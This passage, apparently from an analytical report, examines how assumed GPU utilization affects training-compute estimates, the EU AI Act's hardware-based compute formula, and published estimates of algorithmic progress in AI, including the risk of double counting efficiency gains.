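The database's confidence labels can't replace that field. "Confident" means a 90% interval of a factor of three either way, "Likely" a factor of ten, and "Speculative" a factor of 31. The "Confident" label covers both compute figures that developers reported directly and figures that Epoch AI calculated from known hours and a guessed utilization. The calculated figures qualify because a guess between 30% and 50% is off by less than a factor of three if the true utilization is also in that range.

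When a source doesn't state the estimation method, dividing the compute by the chip-hours, by 3,600 and by the peak rate gives the implied utilization. A result of exactly 30% or 40% probably means that somebody assumed that utilization. An implausibly high result may mean that the compute and chip-hours cover different work. For example, Epoch AI's compute totals include the training of any earlier model that the developer built on, while the hours in a paper may cover only the latest stage.

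Even a compute figure from a developer's paper may depend on the hardware hours, because the developer may also have calculated it from GPU time.

### How errors in utilization carry over

If the chips, the time and the peak rate are right, the estimate is wrong by the same factor as the utilization:

estimated compute / true compute = assumed utilization / true utilization

Assuming 30% utilization when the true figure is 45% understates the compute by a third (0.30 / 0.45 = 0.67). If the analyst makes the same relative error for every model, the estimated growth rate of compute is still correct.

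Growth rates go wrong when true utilization changes over time and the assumed value doesn't. Let U₀ be the true utilization in the first year, and suppose that it grows by a factor g each year. After t years,

true compute / estimated compute = (U₀ / assumed utilization) × gᵗ

Epoch AI's central estimate is that utilization grows 1.1× a year, which compounds to 1.1⁵ = 1.61 over five years. Assuming constant utilization therefore understates the compute of runs at the end of that period by a factor of 1.6, on top of any error in the first year. If the assumption is 30% and true utilization starts at 45%, the combined error is 1.5 × 1.61, or about 2.4. That is unlikely, because utilization would have to reach 72%, well above any of the published figures for large runs. It is more plausible that 30% was right at the start and too low five years later, when the true value had reached 48%.

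Such a drift affects estimates of algorithmic progress, because researchers often estimate it as whatever improvement compute can't explain. A simple version of the calculation fits

performance = a + b × ln(compute) + c × year

to a set of models. Here b is the benefit of more compute, and c is the improvement from one year to the next at the same compute. One year of better algorithms is then worth multiplying compute by e^(c/b). Now suppose the researcher has only estimates that hold utilization constant, while true utilization grows 1.1× a year. Apart from a constant, ln(true compute) equals ln(estimated compute) + year × ln 1.1, and substituting this gives

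performance = constant + b × ln(estimated compute) + (c + b × ln 1.1) × year

The coefficient on compute is unchanged, and the coefficient on the year absorbs all of the missing growth. The fitted rate of algorithmic progress becomes e^(c/b) × 1.1. If algorithms really halved the compute needed each year, the researcher would report a gain of 2.2× a year instead of 2×. Over five years, the reported gain would be 52-fold instead of 32-fold.

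The bias has its full effect only if every model's compute is estimated from GPU time with the same assumed utilization. Estimates based on operation counts don't have this error, so the bias shrinks roughly in proportion to their share of the data. Epoch AI chooses utilization from models of the same period, which should reduce the bias further.

Assuming constant utilization can also overstate a run's compute and hide some algorithmic progress, because mixture-of-experts models and 8-bit formats have lowered utilization in many recent runs.

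Differences in utilization between individual runs matter less if they are unrelated to the runs' date, chips or chip-hours. The resulting errors then act as random noise in performance, which makes the fitted coefficients less precise but doesn't bias them. But if larger runs tend to have lower utilization, the estimates exaggerate how much more compute they used than smaller runs, and the fit will understate the benefit of compute.

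### The European Commission's formula

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, and models that pose systemic risk carry extra obligations. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (18 July 2025) allow companies to calculate their total by either method. The guidelines aren't legally binding, but according to the Commission's web page about them, *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, they will guide enforcement, which has included the power to impose fines since 2 August 2026.

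In the annex, the European Commission gives the hardware-based formula as

C = N · L · H · U

where N is the number of chips, L the time in seconds, H the peak rate and U the average utilization. If the number of chips changes during training, the company calculates each period separately and adds the results. If it uses different kinds of chips, it takes an average of their peak rates, weighted by the number of each.

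The Commission lets companies leave out recomputation, so U should be MFU, not HFU. It should also be averaged over all of L, including any stoppages counted in L. The annex calls U the "average percentage of GPU utilisation" without defining it as a share of the peak rate. This could mislead companies, because monitoring software often uses the same term for the share of time a chip is doing any work. A company that entered 95% from such software for a run at 40% of peak would overstate its compute by a factor of 2.4.

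The Commission counts an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one. The company therefore has to use values of U and H for the same number format, or the result can be wrong by a factor of two.

Companies may use any method that is, in their best judgement, accurate to within 30% of the estimate they report, but they must document their assumptions and the uncertainties. The true compute can be between 0.7 and 1.3 times the reported figure. If utilization is the only uncertain input, assuming 40% keeps the estimate within the margin for true values from 28% to 52%. Assuming 30% when the true value is 45% puts the estimate outside the margin, since the true compute is then 1.5 times the estimate. A model with a reported 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP could have used 1.04 × 10²⁵, which is above the 10²⁵ threshold.

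A company can measure its own utilization, so it has to guess only when it estimates compute before training is complete. The Commission had to guess in two worked examples that it used to justify a lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP, which helps determine whether a model counts as general-purpose. In both examples, it took GPU-hours from a model card and assumed 50% utilization.

One of the Commission's examples is an image model with a billion parameters, trained for 200,000 A100-hours. With a peak of 300 TFLOP/s and 50% utilization, the formula gives 1.08 × 10²³ FLOP, just over the threshold. With Epoch AI's early default of 40% for such networks, it would give 8.6 × 10²² FLOP, which is below the threshold. The model exceeds the threshold only if utilization is at least 46%, and the Commission gives no evidence that it is.

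The other example is a language model, also with a billion parameters, trained with 370,000 H100-hours. Assuming 50% utilization, the Commission estimates 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. At six operations per parameter per token, that would take about 108 trillion training tokens, three times the highest number for any other language model on the Commission's list, 36 trillion. If the developer used 36 trillion tokens, utilization was only about 16%. The GPU-hours might also include other work, such as running a larger model to produce training data. Either way, 50% looks much too high for training alone, and a quick operation count would have shown this.

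A single utilization figure is also unsuitable for training that includes a lot of text generation, because generating text uses far less of the hardware's peak rate than training does. The Commission generally wants companies to count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, including compute used to generate synthetic data that isn't publicly accessible. A company that knows the hours spent on generation and on training will get a better estimate by applying the formula to each separately.

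The Commission does not appear to have changed the formula or the 30% margin since July 2025. Debate has centred on the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. An internal note described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for 2026. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged an update and that tens of models were expected to pass the threshold within months, but that the Commission hadn't committed to updating it. The amendment to the AI Act that took effect in July 2026 postponed many rules for high-risk systems, but Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force* (2026) notes that the provisions on general-purpose models continue to apply as planned.

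## How utilization enters trend estimates of algorithmic progress

Published estimates of how quickly the compute needed for a given result falls range from 1.7× to about 60× a year. Part of the spread comes from what each researcher holds fixed, such as accuracy on one test or an average over many, and from whether the estimate covers only operations or everything that makes training cheaper. Higher utilization reduces a run's chip-hours and cost but not its operations, so it belongs in an estimate of progress per dollar and not in one of progress per FLOP. Mixing the two can count the same improvement twice.

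### Operations needed for a fixed accuracy

Hernandez and Brown compared the number of operations needed to reach a fixed accuracy on ImageNet. This number doesn't depend on chip type or training time, so utilization can't affect their 44-fold gain, which works out to 1.68× a year. They list better GPU utilization, better kernels and lower-precision arithmetic among the gains the figure leaves out.

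Measured efficiency does depend on other choices. It often rose by a factor of two to four when Hernandez and Brown changed how quickly the learning rate fell during training, although final accuracy hardly changed. It also depends on the task. In machine translation, the Transformer needed 61 times less compute than a design from three years earlier, an improvement of about 4× a year.

The choice of accuracy target may matter even more. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) calculate that the rate of progress Hernandez and Brown found could vary about tenfold between an easy target and a difficult one. Old networks can reach an easy target with a little more compute, so later networks appear to improve on them less. Hernandez and Brown checked a harder target, the accuracy of ResNet-50, and found that efficiency doubled every 17 months instead of every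 16. This result is reassuring, but it covers only one more target on the same test.

"Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks" estimates that effective compute grew 7.5 million-fold between 2012 and 2018, by multiplying a 25-fold gain in efficiency by 300,000-fold growth in the compute used for the largest runs. Utilization can affect the growth figure, which comes from an OpenAI study that assumed 33% utilization for runs it estimated from GPU time. If OpenAI had estimated every run that way, and true utilization had doubled by 2018, effective compute would have grown 15 million-fold. The 25-fold gain in efficiency would stay the same.

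### A trend fitted to published language models

Retraining old language models at today's scale would be expensive. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) instead fits a trend to published results from 2012 to 2023. It uses each model's loss on one of three standard text datasets, its parameter count N, its number of training tokens D and its publication date. About 231 models had all the necessary information.

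They started from a scaling law, a formula that predicts loss from N and D. They then assumed that better algorithms act like extra parameters and extra data, and that both effects grow exponentially with time:

loss = A / (N × e^(g × years))^α + B / (D × e^(h × years))^β

The constants α and β determine how much a larger model and more data reduce the loss. The fitted values of g and h give the yearly growth in effective parameters and effective data. Since training compute is about 6 × N × D, the compute needed for a given loss falls by a factor of e^(g + h) a year.

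Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute requirement halves about every eight months, a gain of 2.8× a year, but this estimate is quite uncertain. An early version of their paper gives a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. The version published at the NeurIPS conference gives a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months, or 1.5× to 64× a year. The wider interval comes from pooling the results of many formulas. Their preferred formula alone gives a halving time of 6.1 months.

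Utilization does not affect this estimate, because the formula uses parameters and tokens, not GPU time. As with Hernandez and Brown, it can matter only through the separate figure for compute growth. Ho and colleagues extrapolate their trend to a 22,000-fold gain from algorithms between 2014 and 2023. They multiply this by a roughly million-fold growth in training compute, taken from other research, to get a combined factor of 22 billion. That research found that compute doubled about every six months, which would give a factor of only about 260,000 over nine years. Wrong utilization assumptions in the compute data would change the 22 billion but not the 22,000.

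### When larger runs also have better algorithms

The formula gives every model published on the same date the same algorithmic quality. In reality some developers have better methods than others, and they may choose the size of their runs accordingly. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, shows how this can distort the trend. He simplifies the formula to its data term and takes logarithms:

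ln(loss) = constant − β × ln(D) − c × year − β × ε

Here ε is how much better or worse a developer's methods are than the average for that date. The rate of algorithmic progress is c/β. Researchers can't observe ε, so they fit the equation without it.

If the developers with the most data also have the best algorithms, their models do well for both reasons. The fit attributes the whole advantage to data, so it overestimates β and underestimates algorithmic progress. The opposite error can also occur if a developer with much better algorithms releases the leading model without a huge dataset, while a rival tries to catch up by using more data. The fit then makes data look less useful than it is and overestimates algorithmic progress.

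Whitfill simulated both cases using the real dataset sizes and dates. With true progress set at 45% a year, a correlation of 0.5 between data and hidden quality produced an estimate of 16.5%, and a correlation of −0.5 produced an estimate of 93%. He warns that the exact numbers depend on his assumption about how much algorithms differ between developers.

The available evidence hints that Ho and colleagues' estimate of progress is too high. Experiments that keep the algorithm fixed give a β of about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues get about 0.04. Dividing by the larger value would make the growth rate about nine times smaller. The compute requirement would then halve every six years instead of every eight months, a gain of 1.12× a year. Because the growth rate compounds, the 22,000-fold total gain would shrink to about 3-fold, rather than by a factor of nine.

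A total gain of only 3-fold in nine years is hard to believe when the Transformer alone cut the compute needed for translation by a factor of 61. Ho and colleagues attribute the gap between the two values of β to the very different sizes of the models they come from. Whitfill himself calls the factor of nine a first pass. His objection gives more reason to doubt the trend's precision than to revise the trend.

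The problem would be worse if a researcher measured compute in chip-hours instead of operations, because the hidden term would then include each run's utilization.

### Gains that grow with scale

Controlled experiments avoid this bias because the researcher decides how much compute each algorithm gets. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) ran such experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* to find where the 22,000-fold gain came from. They define the gain from a new method as a function f(C), where training with the new method takes C/f(C) operations to match the performance of the old method with C operations. If f(C) is 10 at some scale, the new method needs a tenth of the compute.

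Researchers first removed improvements from a small modern Transformer, such as newer ways of normalizing numbers or encoding the position of tokens. Most of these improvements reduced training compute by less than a factor of two. Together with the switch from the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time, they reduced it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate savings would have given 21.7, so estimates that combine separately published improvements exaggerate progress.

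The researchers then trained LSTMs and Transformers of several sizes and found that the Transformer's advantage grew with compute. To reach a fairly easy level of loss, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute, and to reach a harder one it needed 29 times as much. Extrapolating to the compute of notable models in 2023 gives the following breakdown:

| Source of the gain | Factor at 2023 compute |
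|---|---|
| LSTM to early Transformer | 352× |
| Better balance between model size and data | 3.7× |
| Everything else they include | 2.6× |
| Total | about 3,360× |

This extrapolation extends far beyond the scaling experiments, whose largest Transformer had 29 million parameters, and the result is sensitive to how well the LSTM was tuned. The abstract for the 2026 ICML conference, where Gundlach and colleagues presented the work, gives a total gain of 6,930×, about twice the figure in the latest revision. Roughly halving the total lowers the yearly gain over the 11 years from 2012 to 2023 only from 2.2× to 2.1×.

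Ho and colleagues extrapolated the 22,000-fold gain from 2014, but Gundlach and colleagues compare it with their own total as if both covered 2012 to 2023. A 22,000-fold gain over 11 years is 2.5× a year instead of 3×, so the choice of dates changes the yearly rate more than the revision does.

The measured rate of algorithmic progress depends on which older method serves as the reference. Measured against an LSTM, a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts Transformers appears to become 63% more efficient each year. Measured against a dense Transformer, the same series has a constant twofold advantage, so yearly progress is zero. The 63% yearly gain requires no new inventions, but it would stop if compute stopped growing. Gundlach and colleagues assume that compute grows 4.1× a year, so a 63% yearly gain implies that the Transformer's lead over the LSTM rises about 2.2-fold with every tenfold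 increase in compute.

Byrnes relies on this work when he calls the eight-month halving time mostly an artifact of the method. A commenter on his post objects that Ho and colleagues had models of different sizes from the same years, so the fit should find no progress if later models were no better than earlier ones with the same compute. But nearly all the large models are recent, which makes the effects of size and date hard to separate with limited data. Ho and colleagues also tried formulas in which the benefit of scale could change, and these predicted loss about as well as their main formula. Their data therefore can't show whether algorithms improved steadily or a few changes became more valuable as compute grew.

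Gundlach and colleagues count operations, so higher utilization and FlashAttention cannot affect their estimate. The Transformer's lead over the LSTM would probably be even larger in chip-hours, because the LSTM processes tokens one at a time, which leaves a chip with less work to do in parallel.

### Estimates from benchmark scores

Loss on a fixed text is a poor measure of skills such as programming, but individual tests of those skills soon become too easy to distinguish the best models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 38 benchmarks into one scale. It gives each model a capability value and each benchmark a difficulty value, chosen to best predict 1,324 published scores. Researchers can then compare two models even if nobody tested them on the same benchmark.

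To estimate algorithmic progress, they relate capability to training compute F:

capability = k × ln(F) + b

Here k is the benefit of more compute and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. First, k is estimated within families of models that share a training recipe, so that only compute varies. That k is then used to calculate b for every model and measure how fast b rises among the most capable ones. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k).

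With k at 0.168 and b rising by 0.297 a year, the gain is about 6× a year. But k comes from only 12 Meta models in three Llama families. Estimating k from LLaMA 2 alone gives 4× a year, and estimating it from Llama 3.1 alone gives 20×. Including statistical uncertainty widens the range to between 1× and 50×.

Utilization affects this result through F because Epoch AI, where several of the authors work, bases some of its compute estimates on GPU time and an assumed utilization. If those estimates missed 1.1× annual growth in utilization for every model that sets the trend, the result would be 6× when the true value was about 5.5×. This error is negligible next to the uncertainty in k.

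A forum analysis from December 2025 uses a simpler method and estimates algorithmic progress at about 60× a year. For each of several scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which averages ten benchmarks, it fits a line through the first model to reach that score and each later model that reached it with less training compute than any before. The 60× figure is a weighted average of the slopes of these lines. The median slope gives 16× a year, and the analyst's overall estimate is 20×, with an 80% range from 2× to 200×.

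The analyst calls this catch-up progress, because it measures how little compute others need to reproduce an existing capability. Later developers can train on the outputs of the first model, so they may need far less compute than its developer did. For that reason, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* leaves out models known to be distilled. Later models are also more likely to reason at length before answering, which raises their scores with little extra training compute but uses more compute per answer. Both effects help explain why estimated rates of algorithmic progress are higher when based on benchmark scores than on loss.

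Errors in compute matter more in the catch-up analysis because it selects the models with the lowest compute, so a single underestimate can set the trend. A few such errors led an early version of the analysis to estimate progress at 200× a year. The first model to reach each score also has a large influence. At a score of 45, the trend line starts with xAI's Grok 3. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same score about a week later with an estimated tenth of the compute, but it is implausible that algorithms improved tenfold in that week.

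A wrong utilization figure could have a similar effect on a smaller scale. If two models were released eight months apart and an analyst assumed 45% utilization for the older one when it was actually 30%, the analyst would overstate the older model's compute by a factor of 1.5. Over eight months, that error would multiply the estimated yearly rate by 1.5^(12/8), or about 1.8.

| Estimate | Result held fixed | Gain per year | How utilization can affect it |
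|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Accuracy on ImageNet | 1.7× | Not at all |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Loss on standard texts | 2.8× | Not at all |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Loss, compared with an LSTM | 2.1× | Not at all |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Combined benchmark scale | 6× | Through estimated compute |
| Forum analysis of catch-up | Benchmark average | 16–60× | Through estimated compute |

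### Progress per FLOP, per chip-hour and per dollar

All the rates in the table are gains per FLOP. Multiplying a gain per FLOP by the growth in utilization and in a chip's peak FLOP per second gives the gain per chip-hour. Using growth in peak FLOP per dollar instead of peak FLOP per second gives the gain per dollar. The next table applies these conversions to Ho and colleagues' 2.8×, using Epoch AI's estimates of 1.1× a year for utilization, 1.41× for peak FLOP per second and 1.3× for peak FLOP per dollar.

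| Unit of cost | Calculation | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP | 2.83 | 2.8× |
| Equivalent GPU-hour (converted by peak rate) | 2.83 × 1.1 | 3.1× |
| Hour on the chips of the day | 2.83 × 1.1 × 1.41 | 4.4× |
| Dollar | 2.83 × 1.1 × 1.3 | 4.0× |

The inputs cover different periods and models, so the results are only illustrative, but they show that claims of 3× and 4× a year can be consistent.

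The assumed growth in utilization can matter a great deal when it compounds. An early interactive model from Epoch AI, as the forum estimate for retraining GPT-3 summarizes it, used 2.3× a year for algorithms and 1.35× for hardware efficiency. Over the four years after GPT-3, this gives

- 2.3⁴ ≈ 28 times less compute, and
- (2.3 × 1.35)⁴ ≈ 93 times less hardware time on equivalent chips.

With growth of 1.1× a year instead of 1.35×, the reduction in hardware time would be (2.3 × 1.1)⁴, or about 41-fold. That is less than half as large as before, though the reduction in compute would still be 28-fold.

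A rate of 1.35× a year looks too high for utilization alone. Over four years it compounds to 3.3×, which would have raised GPT-3's utilization from 19.6% to 65%, well above any published figure for a large run. At 1.1× a year, utilization would have reached only 29%, which several large runs had exceeded by then. But the 1.35× also includes a switch to smaller number formats, so an analyst who had already used an 8-bit peak rate to convert GPU-hours to compute would count part of that switch twice.

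### Counting the same gain twice

Byrnes suspects that high estimates of algorithmic progress contain this kind of double counting. His example of the company that buys more chips and then restores its utilization from 40% to 60% shows how this can happen.

Suppose the number of chips rises by half. Before the repair, the larger cluster performs as many operations per hour as the old one did, because 1.5 × 40/60 = 1. The repair then raises the rate to 1.5 times the original.

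An outside observer would record 1.5× growth in the company's training compute. If the company also reports a 1.5× algorithmic improvement and the observer multiplies the two, effective compute appears to have grown 2.25×. This counts the repair twice, once as compute and once as algorithmic progress. The true figure is 1.5×, because the model still needs as many operations as before.

The same thing can happen with a new number format. Suppose a company replaces its chips with an equal number of new ones, which have the same 16-bit speed but can also do 8-bit arithmetic at twice that speed. After much work on the software, its engineers train in the 8-bit format without harming the model. Training becomes 1.3 times as fast, and utilization falls from 40% of the 16-bit peak to 26% of the 8-bit peak.

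| | More chips | New 8-bit format |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in total peak rate | 1.5× | 2× |
| Change in utilization | 60% to 60% | 40% to 26% |
| Growth in operations per hour | 1.5× | 1.3× |
| Result if the engineers' gain is added again | 2.25× | 1.69× |

The new format could lead to an even larger error. An observer who saw only the specification sheet might multiply a twofold hardware gain by the engineers' 1.3× and get 2.6×. That is twice the real gain, because it leaves out the fall in utilization.

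The example assumes that the 8-bit format leaves the model's learning unchanged. If the model learned slightly less from each training step and needed 5% more operations to reach the same result, the true gain would be 1.3 / 1.05, or 1.24×. Algorithmic efficiency per FLOP would have fallen slightly, even though training became faster and cheaper.

The engineers could fairly reply that they caused all of the growth, in the sense that without their repair the company would have paid for 50% more chips and got no additional operations from them. By the same reasoning, the new chips also caused all of it, since the old cluster had nothing to repair. Either change alone would have left the number of operations the same, and together they raised it by a factor of 1.5.

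This is a difference between causal credit and bookkeeping. Causes that depend on each other can each deserve credit for the whole gain, but factors in a product have to multiply to the true total. Two consistent accounts are possible here:

- Count the new chips at their old utilization, giving 1.5× for hardware and 1.0× for engineering.
- Count the hardware at the utilization it had before the repair, giving 1.0× for hardware and 1.5× for engineering.

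A third option is to divide the credit equally. Ho and colleagues do something similar when they divide improvements in loss between compute and algorithms using Shapley values, a game theory method that averages each factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could be added. In Byrnes' example, an equal split gives chips and engineering a factor of √1.5 each, or about 1.22, and the two multiply to 1.5.

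The best account depends on the question. Someone deciding whether to hire engineers should compare the cluster with and without their work, which gives the full 1.5×. But an estimate of effective compute based on measured training FLOP should not include a separate factor for the repair, because the measured FLOP already include its effect.

### Amodei's estimate of 4× a year

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gave one of the best-known estimates in a 2025 essay that Byrnes quotes at length. Amodei uses the term "compute multipliers" for improvements that let a company reach the same performance for less money. A twofold multiplier might let a model score 40% on a programming task after $5 million of training instead of $10 million. He counts both changes to the model's design and better ways of running it on the hardware as multipliers, and says new generations of hardware have the same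 effect.

He then recalls that his team estimated a gain of about 1.68× a year in 2020, the rate Hernandez and Brown found. He adds that progress has probably sped up since and that the earlier figure leaves out efficiency and hardware. He guesses that the current rate is "maybe ~4x/year" but doesn't break this number down, so it is unclear how much comes from needing fewer operations.

The passage can be read in at least two ways. If the 4× includes everything that lowers cost, dividing by Epoch AI's rates for hardware prices and utilization leaves 4 / (1.3 × 1.1), or about 2.8× a year, for progress per FLOP. This matches Ho and colleagues' estimate almost exactly. If the 4× refers only to algorithms that need fewer operations, progress per FLOP is much faster than they found. The passage mentions hardware and efficiency just before the number, which favours the broader reading but doesn't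 confirm it. The match with 2.8× doesn't confirm it either, since the true contributions of hardware prices and utilization at Anthropic could be quite different from Epoch AI's averages.

Byrnes finds growth of 4× a year implausible because it would compound to about 16,000-fold over seven years, and he thinks Amodei must mean at least 3,000-fold since the first large Transformers. He estimates that improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018, apart from the Transformer itself, amount to perhaps 10×. He concludes that better data, longer contexts and a good deal of double counting probably make up the rest.

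Commenters reply that Amodei was describing the current rate, not an average over seven years. The quoted passage supports them, since it gives a lower rate for 2020 and says progress has sped up. If the rate had been 1.68× until 2020 and then risen steadily to 4× by 2025, the total over seven years would be about 330-fold, a tenth of Byrnes' minimum. Byrnes answers that easy improvements should have been more plentiful early on. He also points out that Amodei mentions occasional multipliers of about 10×, and three of those would make 1,000-fold. Neither side can test its reading without a list of the multipliers.

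A gain of 4× per dollar can include cheaper chips and higher utilization without double counting if one multiplies it by growth in spending. Double counting comes from multiplying it by compute growth instead, a step the quoted passage doesn't contain. Epoch AI measured growth in training compute at 4.17× a year, which already includes faster chips and any rise in utilization. On the broader reading, effective compute grows by 4.17 × 2.8, or about 11.7× a year. Using the full 4× would give 16.7×, and after three years the total would be nearly three times too high.
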